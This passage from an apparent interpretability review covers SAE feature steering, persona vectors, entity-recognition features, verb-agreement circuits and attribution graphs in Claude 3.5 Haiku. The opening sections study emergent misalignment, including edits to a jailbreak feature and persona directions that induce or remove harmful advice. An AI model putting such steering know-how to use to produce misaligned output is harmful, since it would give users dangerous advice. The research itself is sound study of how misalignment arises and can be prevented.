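| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5% | 4.63% | 0.06% |

The comparison rules out the possibility that steering with just any feature that changes under fine-tuning would produce the same effect. It also shows that a label based on what activates a feature can help predict the feature's effect, though most of the selected features still failed. Three of the four successful Llama features had also appeared in an earlier replication that selected features differently.

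The strongest features had much larger effects than these averages. Editing a jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B led to 62% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning that model produced at most 35%. This is an impressive demonstration of control, but the edit probably doesn't match what fine-tuning does to the feature, because it causes so much more misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had risen and how well it steered the model. They tested only features that had already changed a lot, which makes a correlation harder to find, but the result agrees with the ranking in GPT-4o.

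A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict whether lowering it would remove misalignment. Lowering one Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% for all three kinds of harmful advice. But lowering the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it. In those models, the fine-tuned behaviour probably depends at least partly on other features.

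### Persona vectors and ablation

Researchers can also find persona directions without an SAE, by comparing a model's average states when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues (2025) call these directions persona vectors. According to Vetter and colleagues, their work and that of other groups shows that fine-tuning on different subjects leads to similar directions for emergent misalignment.

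Nadaf looked for such directions in Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal states came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would.

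Removing these directions from the model's states throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions existed before fine-tuning and that they affect how misalignment develops. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented misalignment by blocking that learning, not just by keeping the behaviour from spreading to other subjects. The results also come from only one model.

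Ablating features in an already misaligned model gives more direct evidence of what its behaviour depends on. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that ablating the persona direction in a Qwen 2.5 model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%. About half of the misalignment in this experiment therefore depended on the persona direction.

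The remaining half could come from other changes, but the figure may also understate the direction's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that backups can exist at other tokens as well as in other features.

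## The unknown-entity feature: strong steering, weak evidence of use

The steering experiments on the toxic persona feature left open whether the feature affects behaviour at its ordinary values. Che and Li tested ordinary values directly for a different feature, one that is active on the names of people and things a model doesn't know. Earlier steering experiments had suggested that this feature helps the model decide when to decline a question.

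### Finding the features

For *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some labels are wrong, since the model can get facts about a city right by chance.

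They then ran public SAEs on the model's state at the last token of each name. For every feature, they compared how often it was active on the two groups:

$$s_j = (\text{share of unknown entities with } f_j > 0) - (\text{share of known entities with } f_j > 0)$$

A feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by their lowest score, so a feature that only detects unknown films would rank badly. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random text. The top feature was the unknown-entity feature, in layer 15. Reversing the subtraction gave a known-entity feature, in layer 13.

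The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, and the known-entity feature was active on 6%.

The features are unlikely to measure only how surprising a token is, even though famous names are easier to predict token by token. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between a token's probability and the feature's activation was 0.07 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature.

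### Making the model decline or invent

The SAEs came from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They added the unknown-entity feature's direction at every position from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. The model then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player.

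Adding the known-entity direction could make the model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Without steering, it declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but with steering it made up an answer. Across all the questions, though, this edit lowered refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B the equivalent edit did not lower them at all.

Ferrando and colleagues made large edits, multiplying the direction by 400 to 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the model's state. They also show the model's answers to one question, about the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst, at a range of strengths. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". At 200 it replied that it had no access to personal details, at 500 it replied that he was presumably a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 it produced part of a word and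 then declined to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also investigated how the feature could act. Attention layers contain units called heads, and some heads in layers 18 and 20 fetch facts from the last token of a name. For the song "Boombastic", for example, they fetch "Jamaican" and "reggae". These heads attend more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. So the unknown-entity feature might make the model decline to answer by interfering with its recall of facts.

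In a further experiment, they removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. From every matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that lies along the direction:

$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Here d is a unit-length row vector. After this edit, no layer can add anything along d. The edited model declined far fewer questions about unknown entities. This is better evidence of use than the steering results, because it shows that removing something from the model weakens the behaviour.

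### Repeating the published steering

Che and Li first checked the original findings. On 800 entities not used to choose the features, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature with an AUC of 0.75. The unknown-entity feature did much worse than the probes Galeone and colleagues built for invented names, which were perfect.

They then repeated the steering at a strength of 400 on 400 questions about unknown entities. They measured knowledge abstention, in which the model expresses uncertainty, claims to lack access, declines, or says that the entity doesn't exist instead of answering. The rate rose from 33.0% to 79.0%, and by at least 42 percentage points for each of the four types of entity. All four kinds of abstention at least doubled, so the steering did more than make one stock phrase more likely.

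The measured size of the effect depends on how the answers are scored. Ferrando and colleagues searched for set phrases that often appear in refusals. Scored that way, the same steered answers show 92.3% abstention, compared with 79.0% when Che and Li used a language model as the judge. The unsteered rate is nearly the same under both methods. Part of the gap may arise because Che and Li counted an answer as substantive if it supplied a fact after expressing doubt. The judge's balanced accuracy was 94% on 574 responses that two people had also labelled.

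### Ordinary and extreme values

To set the feature to a chosen value f*, Che and Li had to correct the simple edit that moves the state by (f* − f) along d. That edit assumes that a step of length 1 along d raises the activation by 1. Because this feature's encoder weights and decoder direction differ, the step raises it by only about 0.28. They therefore used

$$x' = x + \frac{f^* - p(x)}{g}\, d, \qquad g = w \cdot d \approx 0.28$$

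where w contains the feature's encoder weights and p(x) is the encoder's score before weak values are set to zero. The same number shows how far the published steering goes. Adding 400 times d raises the score by about 113, from a median of 4.8 to 117.8. Without intervention, the highest value in 400 questions was 31.7.

Che and Li compared two values of the feature on 400 new questions about unknown entities, changing it only at the last token of each name. One value was near the 95th percentile of the feature's ordinary values, and the other was the value that the published steering reaches.

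| Setting | Value | Questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Median of 4.8 | 148 of 400 (37.0%) |
| High but ordinary | 15.5 | 154 of 400 (38.5%) |
| Value reached by published steering | 117.8 | 196 of 400 (49.0%) |

Setting the feature to the ordinary value raised abstention by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), which is compatible with no effect and rules out a large one on these questions. Setting it to the extreme value raised abstention by 12.0 points. The same kind of test can detect effects at ordinary values, because setting a separate refusal direction to an ordinary value raised refusals by 29 points.

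The edit raised the feature from 4.8 to 15.5. In a later experiment with matched questions, the feature was on average 4.6 higher for an unknown entity than for a known one, so the increase was more than twice that difference. If the feature's ordinary activity were a main reason why the model abstains, an increase this large should have had a visible effect.

However, we can't compare the 12-point rise directly with the 46-point rise from the published steering. Both edits brought the feature to about the same value at the last token of the name, but the published steering also changed every later token in the prompt. Much of its effect seems to depend on those later tokens. Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature for its activity on the name, so the strongest steering result partly comes from positions where they did not test what the feature detects. Che and Li tried the ordinary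 value at only one token, and smaller effects at several tokens might add up.

The steering used to test attention was also closer to the feature's natural range than the steering that produced refusals. For their statistical tests of attention, Ferrando and colleagues used a strength of 100, which would raise the activation by about 28, near the highest value that Che and Li observed without intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the name significantly more than nine out of ten random features did. So at values it occasionally reaches on its own, the feature may affect the heads that recall facts without having much effect on whether the model abstains.

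### One game, two names

Che and Li tested the known-entity feature with pairs of questions that name the same thing differently, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" On 500 pairs, using the common name instead of the rare one raised both the model's accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the feature's activation.

If the feature carried this advantage, copying its value from the common name into the question with the rare name should make the model more accurate. Doing so changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. Copying the model's whole state at the same layer and token recovered 10.6 of the 11.2 points. So the information behind the advantage was present where the researchers made the edit, but this feature didn't carry it.

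The comparison favours the whole state, though, because the whole state may include information the model has already computed about the game, perhaps even its genre. A feature that only marks a name as familiar could not supply the genre, even if it was important for deciding whether to answer. The alias test is therefore good evidence that the feature doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the feature's role in abstention.

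### Installation, removal and rescue

For abstention, Che and Li matched questions about known and unknown entities of the same type. In each pair, c₀ is the question about the known entity and c₁ the one about the unknown entity. Z₀ and Z₁ are the feature's values on those questions without intervention. A(c, z) is the share of pairs in which the model abstains on question c when the feature is set to z. The difference between the two shares without intervention is the natural contrast:

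$$\Delta = A(c_1, Z_1) - A(c_0, Z_0)$$

Gemma 2 2B abstained on 86 of 148 questions about unknown entities and on 45 of the 148 paired questions about known ones. The natural contrast is therefore 27.7 percentage points.

*Installation* starts by running the question about the unknown entity and recording Z₁. The researcher then runs the question about the known entity with the feature set to Z₁, and measures how much more often the model abstains:

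$$\text{installation} = \frac{A(c_0, Z_1) - A(c_0, Z_0)}{\Delta}$$

This fraction measures sufficiency. It is 1 if installing the feature's value makes the model abstain as often as it does for unknown entities, and 0 if installing it changes nothing on average.

*Removal* copies the value the other way. The researcher runs the question about the unknown entity with the feature set to Z₀, and measures how much less often the model abstains:

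$$\text{removal} = \frac{A(c_1, Z_1) - A(c_1, Z_0)}{\Delta}$$

*Downstream rescue* requires two edits to the question about the unknown entity. An edit in an earlier layer first changes the feature and makes the model abstain less. With that edit still in place, the researcher restores the feature to Z₁ in its own layer and measures how much of the lost abstention returns:

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{A_{U+R} - A_U}{A(c_1, Z_1) - A_U}$$

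A_U is the abstention rate with the earlier edit alone, and A_{U+R} is the rate when the feature is also restored. If the earlier edit reduced abstention by 20 points and restoring the feature brought back 15, the result would be 0.75, meaning that most of the edit's effect passed through the feature. Che and Li measure use by the larger of removal and rescue, because a feature the model uses can score low on either one.

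The table shows the results for both published features on the 148 pairs. For the known-entity feature, installation means copying the low value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one.

| Feature and test | Began to abstain | Stopped abstaining | Fraction of natural contrast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity, installation | 13 | 8 | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
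| Unknown-entity, removal | 8 | 11 | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Known-entity, installation | 10 | 8 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |
| Known-entity, removal | 5 | 13 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.39 |

Installing the unknown-entity feature's value led to 13 new abstentions and 8 new answers, a net change of 5 out of 41, or 0.12. All four intervals include zero, although the one for removing the known-entity feature only just does. By contrast, installation and removal each gave about 0.95 for a set of verb-agreement features in the same audit.

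Che and Li conclude that these features carry only a small fraction of the natural contrast. That is the best reading of the estimates, but 148 pairs are too few to establish how small the fraction is. For the unknown-entity feature, the interval for installation reaches a third of the contrast. Still, the results make it very unlikely that either feature alone, at this one token, accounts for most of the difference in abstention.

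The exchange may have a weak effect partly because the feature detects unknown entities imperfectly. Its AUC is 0.75, so it often has similar values on the two questions in a pair, or a higher value on the known entity. Exchanging similar values can't change much, whatever the later layers do with them. The two questions also differ in more than familiarity, because they are about different entities.

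Che and Li did not run the rescue test on either published feature. Their measures of use, 0.07 for the unknown-entity feature and 0.20 for the known-entity feature, are therefore only lower bounds. They accept that a weak result doesn't rule out other causal roles.

### Opposite results for dense directions

The model might still use familiarity at this token, but represent it in a way that no single SAE feature captures. To test this, Che and Li built a direction without an SAE, by subtracting the average state for known entities from the average for unknown ones. They call this direction dense because it can combine contributions from many features. They built one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, using entities they left out of the tests.

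| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 148 | 400 |
| Natural contrast in abstention | 27.7 points | 44.75 points |
| Installation | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Removal | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Downstream rescue | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Llama abstained on 30% of questions about known entities and 74.75% of questions about unknown ones. Installing the direction's values from unknown entities in the questions about known entities raised abstention to 70%, closing 89% of the 44.75-point gap. But removing the direction's value from questions about unknown entities lowered abstention by only 3 points, to 71.75%.

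Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Removal lowered abstention by 16.9 points, well over half the natural contrast, while installation raised it by only 7.4 points.

A backup component could explain Llama's results by keeping the model abstaining after the direction is removed. In Gemma, the direction seems to be needed together with something else to make the model abstain.

In the rescue tests, restoring the direction recovered few of the lost abstentions. In Llama, an edit in layer 12 lowered the number of abstentions from 299 to 249 out of 400, and restoring the direction in layer 15 brought back 13 of the 50 lost abstentions. If the layer 12 edit had disabled both the direction and its backup, restoring the direction should have brought back more. The edit probably acted mostly on other information that affects abstention. In Gemma, restoring the direction brought back 2 of 22 lost abstentions.

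The most useful comparison for the published features is in Gemma, where Che and Li tested the dense direction and the unknown-entity feature on the same 148 pairs. Removing the dense direction eliminated 61% of the natural contrast, but removing the feature's value eliminated only 7%. Information at the last token of the name therefore affects abstention, but the feature carries little of it. The model may represent familiarity across many features, or the dense direction may include other differences between known and unknown entities that affect the decision.

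### One token or the whole model

The weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues remains the strongest evidence that the model uses the unknown-entity direction, and Che and Li did not repeat it. Their audit changed one feature at one layer and token, while the weight edit removes the direction at every layer and token. The two findings are compatible, because a direction could matter a great deal across the whole prompt even if changing it in one place has little effect.

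But the weight edit doesn't isolate the feature, because it removes everything the model writes along that direction, including contributions from other features that overlap with it. Ferrando and colleagues compared their steering with ten random features, but that comparison doesn't show how much removing a random direction from the weights would reduce refusals. The result of the edit supports the claim that the model uses something along this direction, but doesn't establish that it uses the SAE feature's record of whether an entity is familiar.

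Ferrando and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. A natural next experiment would swap the feature's ordinary values at every token from the name to the end of the prompt. If abstention then changed with the swapped values, the audit's weak results would mostly be due to its choice of a single token. If abstention still barely changed, the argument that the model uses the feature would depend on whatever else lies along the direction.

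Other results from Gemma 2 2B show that the effect of an intervention depends heavily on which component is changed. Galeone and colleagues failed to steer the model with the entity feature in layer 22. Changing that feature can't affect the fact-recalling heads in layers 18 and 20, which may be why steering failed there but worked with the feature in layer 15. Galeone and colleagues also ablated the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished invented entities from real ones, and the model's behaviour did not change.

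The audited models are small, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.81, but steering with it did not improve the model's judgement about when to refuse. Ablating 200 features together had a much larger effect than ablating random sets of the same size, but it made the model invent more answers without improving its judgement of when it knew the answer. When a language model graded the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

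## Features as steps in a computation: verb agreement and two-step recall

The audit of the unknown-entity feature started from one feature that tracks a concept and found little sign that the model relies on it. Researchers can also start from a behaviour, find the features that affect it most, and trace how those features affect one another. The result is a circuit, a part of the model's computation that leads from the input to the answer. Proposing a circuit is a stronger claim than labelling one feature, because it also predicts which later features will change when researchers change an earlier one.

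Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced circuits for subject–verb agreement in two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
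| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. This makes verb agreement convenient for causal tests, because changing one word reverses the correct answer.

### Estimating a feature's effect from a gradient

Marks and colleagues used SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. They treated each feature and each SAE's error at each token as variables in the model's computation. Including the errors lets a circuit contain information that the features miss.

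A feature's indirect effect is the change in the model's answer when the feature takes its value from the partner prompt:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

Here x is a prompt such as "The teacher", a is the feature's activation on it, and a′ is its activation on "The teachers". The measure m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". This is an interchange of one feature, and measuring it exactly would take a separate run for every feature at every token. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the gradient:

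$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Two forward runs give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the features at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 4 on "The teacher" and 1 on "The teachers", and that each extra unit lowers m by 0.2. Replacing the 4 with the 1 should then change m by −0.2 × (1 − 4) = 0.6, in favour of "are". Templeton and colleagues used the same idea to calculate the attribution for the addition feature, but they compared the feature's activation with zero instead of with its value on a partner prompt.

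A gradient describes only very small changes, so the estimate fails where a feature's effect grows or levels off between the two values. To reduce this error, Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between a′ and a. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. The single gradient was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging helped considerably.

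### Assembling the circuit

To build a circuit, the researchers average each estimate over many pairs of prompts and keep the features and errors whose effects exceed a threshold. They score a link between two features by multiplying the difference in the earlier feature between the two prompts by its effect on the later feature and by the later feature's effect on m. They then keep the strongest links and label the features.

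For agreement across a relative clause, the circuits in both models contain two routes that begin with features detecting whether the subject is singular or plural. On one route, these features feed into later ones that make the matching verb form more likely. The other route includes features that detect where the clause begins and ends, and it moves the information about the subject to the clause's last token, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active through a whole noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural.

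The circuits show how one feature can detect a property of the input while another promotes the output. An early feature can respond to plural nouns without directly favouring "are", and still affect the verb by activating later features. The circuits also give evidence about how the model uses the early feature, which neither its activations nor its logit weights could provide.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

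Marks and colleagues test a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value over the dataset and checking how well the model still chooses the verb. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The three terms are average scores for the model with only the circuit C working normally, for the intact model M, and for the model with everything fixed at its average (∅). If these scores were 3.3, 4 and 0.5, the faithfulness would be (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8.

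On pairs not used to find the circuits, about 100 features and errors accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma's. The test left out the first third of each circuit because early features respond to particular words, and the test pairs contained different words.

The small numbers are impressive, but they make the features look somewhat more explanatory than they are. A single SAE error can contain a whole vector of unexplained information, and performance dropped severely when the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream. The circuits they interpreted in detail also explain much less. To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 features and errors remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so the account of two routes covers only about a fifth of the models' performance.

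They also ran the opposite test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Removing only a few of the circuit's members eliminated performance, even with all the SAE errors left in place. This is good evidence that the models depend on these features.

The comparison with neurons is less secure. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance, but they counted each coordinate of the residual stream and of the layers' outputs as a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons inside the MLP layers give circuits as sparse as those from SAEs. The size of a circuit also depends on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, describes a circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features, found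 by optimising the choice of features directly.

The earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* tests whether people's labels for features predict the effect of an ablation. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's internal states to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier was right about the profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. They then inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54%, close to chance.

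Accuracy on profession rose after the ablation, which would not have happened if the ablation had only damaged the model. The classifier must therefore have been relying on some of the removed features. But the features' labels were based on both the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it affected, so the result does not show that activations alone would have been enough to label them.

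### Exchanging 147 agreement features

Che and Li used the agreement features as an example of strong evidence for sufficiency and use in the same audit that covered the unknown-entity feature. They treated 147 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled in Pythia-70M as one set. The features are in the residual stream after each of the model's six layers, and Che and Li changed them only at the last token before the verb.

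Che and Li first had to write new sentences, because the published training and test sets share the same twenty groups of nouns, and 113 of the 120 test examples repeat training content. A high score on that test set could reflect features that work only for those nouns. For the final test, they built 58 new groups of nouns with four singular–plural pairs in each, or 232 pairs in total.

They measured the logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. This averaged −3.21 for plural subjects and 4.10 for singular ones, a natural contrast of 7.32. Swapping the feature values between singular and plural prompts almost completely reversed the model's verb preference. Putting the singular values into the plural prompts raised the score from −3.21 to 3.71, which is 0.946 of the contrast. Putting the plural values into the singular prompts lowered it from 4.10 to −2.85, or 0.951 of the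 contrast.

In the rescue test, editing 60 features of the token embeddings lowered the score for singular subjects from 4.10 to 2.89. Restoring the 147 later features raised it to 3.95, recovering 0.877 of the loss. Most of the edit's effect on the verb therefore passed through these later features. However, the edit removed only about a sixth of the natural contrast, so this test covers less of the behaviour than the other two.

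Other checks support the result. Editing random sets of the same number of features, with similar rates of activity, changed the score by only 0.28 to 0.65, though the edit to the agreement features moved the state only about twice as far as these edits did. Using average singular or plural values instead of the values from the exact partner prompt gave fractions of about 0.96 in both directions, so the features seem to carry the subject's number rather than details of the particular sentence.

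This is much stronger evidence of use than any for the unknown-entity feature, but the agreement test exchanged a large set of features after every layer, while the unknown-entity test exchanged a single feature after one layer. The agreement set also includes features after the last layer, where the model's state is one step from the logits. Copying values there partly copies a decision the model has already made, much as Galeone and colleagues' direction for JSON did. Exchanging only the features in the early layers would show how much of the effect comes from steps before that decision.

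### Two ways of writing the same values

Che and Li repeated the experiment with another method of setting the features. The results above use the decoder update, the usual edit along the decoder directions, made for all the selected features at once. Because the features' directions overlap, moving the state along one direction also changes the SAE encoder's readings for other features, so the readings do not exactly match the requested values. With the encoder-constrained update, Che and Li instead searched for a change to the state that makes them match almost exactly.

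The table gives the fraction of the behaviour that each test recovered, with the average scores before and after the exchange.

| Test | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 0.946 (−3.21 to 3.71) | 0.799 (−3.21 to 2.64) |
| Removal | 0.951 (4.10 to −2.85) | 0.981 (4.10 to −3.08) |
| Rescue | 0.877 (2.89 to 3.95) | 0.560 (2.89 to 3.57) |
| Pairs with the expected verb after installation | 229 of 232 | 230 of 232 |
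| Average error in the score after installation | 0.60 | 1.48 |

The method that was more accurate at setting the features was less accurate at reproducing the behaviour. Che and Li explain that later layers take their input from the residual stream, not from the SAE's encoder. Two edits can produce the same feature values in the encoder but leave the residual stream in different states.

In the earlier French and formality example, adding either (2, 0) or (1, −1) to the state raises the encoder's reading of French by 2, but adding (1, −1) also makes the text less formal. A later layer that depends on formality would respond differently to the two edited states.

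The decoder update should be closer to the natural difference between two prompts, because it only replaces the selected features' contributions with those from the partner prompt. The encoder-constrained update has to add whatever else is needed to correct the readings, and those additions may not occur in either prompt. Che and Li did not identify which of these additions weakened the effect.

The results of removing the features barely depended on the method, and both methods nearly always produced the expected verb. The conclusion that the model uses these features is therefore reliable. The estimate of how much of the behaviour they can reproduce is less reliable, because it ranges from 80% to 95% even when the features, prompts and requested values are the same.

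### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Verb agreement requires little more than one fact about the subject. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on behaviours with more steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

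The method replaces SAEs with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts the output of an MLP layer from the layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

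For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how active features affect each other and the output. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the effect of one unit of s on the input to t. The links into a feature add up to its total input. If a Texas feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6 on a feature that promotes "Austin", for example, it contributes 3 to that feature's input.

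The links add up in this simple way only because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, so that each attention head attends to the same tokens, with the same weights, as in the original run. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to a particular token. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model gives the opposite of "small" in French, the features for antonyms seem to act on the features for "large" by changing where heads attend, and the graph misses this link. The graph would also miss the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues proposed, in which the unknown-entity feature reduces attention to a name.

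The transcoder also makes errors. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in a smaller, 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. To study a single prompt, they add back what the transcoder misses as error terms, which makes the output match the original model's exactly. These terms have no interpretation and no links leading into them, so any step that passes through an error term is unexplained.

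Even an exact match in the output doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the model. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases below are successes they selected, and they note that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

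### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

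Lindsey and colleagues tested the links by clamping one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features lowered the activity of the Texas and "Austin" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features lowered the activity of the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for naming a capital stopped the model from answering with a capital. General damage to the model would be unlikely to remove the effect of one part of the question and preserve that of the other.

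The effects on other features should be interpreted with some caution, because the researchers held features fixed up to a chosen layer in these experiments, which forced some direct effects to agree with the graph. They regard the model's final output as the most important test because holding those features fixed does not determine that output.

They then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. To find the features for California, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

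### Why a specific new answer is a stronger test

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature, success only required words about the bridge to become more likely. The Dallas exchange would have failed if the model had answered "California", "Los Angeles" or "Oakland", even though all three fit the topic of the added features. The researchers predicted a single city, Sacramento, which appears in neither the prompt nor the features' label. To produce it, the model had to combine the new state with the part of the question that asks for a capital.

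That combination could be very simple. The California features might raise the scores of all Californian cities while the "capital" features raise the scores of all capitals, so Sacramento would score highest because it belongs to both groups. Even then, the state would be an intermediate step between Dallas and the answer, as the graph represents it. Exchanging the other parts of the combination as well can reveal more about how it works, as Lindsey and colleagues did for different prompts.

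| Task | Features exchanged | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Texas → California | Austin | Sacramento |
| Opposite of "small" | Size → temperature | "Large" | An opposite of "hot" |
| Opposite of "small" | Antonym → synonym | "Large" | A synonym of "small" |
| Year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" → "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" | 1995 | 1998 |

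They ran the two exchanges on "small" in English, French and Chinese. The replacement features came from English prompts, but the model always gave its new answer in the language of the prompt it was answering. A third exchange changed the language and kept the rest of the question. The word, the operation and the language therefore behave like separate parts that the model combines. This would be hard to explain if each feature only promoted a list of words.

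Volume 36 in the citation appeared in 1995, and 36 + 1959 = 1995, so the last digit of the year comes from adding 6 and 9. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active here and also when the model adds 36 and 59 in an ordinary sum. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the last digit of the year to 8, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

Some of the edits were much stronger than normal activations, which limits what these results show about how the model normally works. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on a prompt that asks for a synonym, though the answer changed at about four times. In the question about Dallas, replacing the Texas features with those for places that aren't US states also took a stronger edit than replacing them with those for other states. Lindsey and colleagues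 suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit for the original prompt.

Negative clamping also pushes features beyond their ordinary values. A strong exchange can override the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so it doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through Texas. Che and Li's installation test on the agreement features is better on this point because it uses values from ordinary prompts and measures how much of the behaviour those values reproduce. The Haiku experiments provide better evidence about how the model combines intermediate steps, but no comparable estimate of how much it depends on them.

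### A rhyme chosen in advance

An intermediate step can also concern a word that the model has not written yet. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line.

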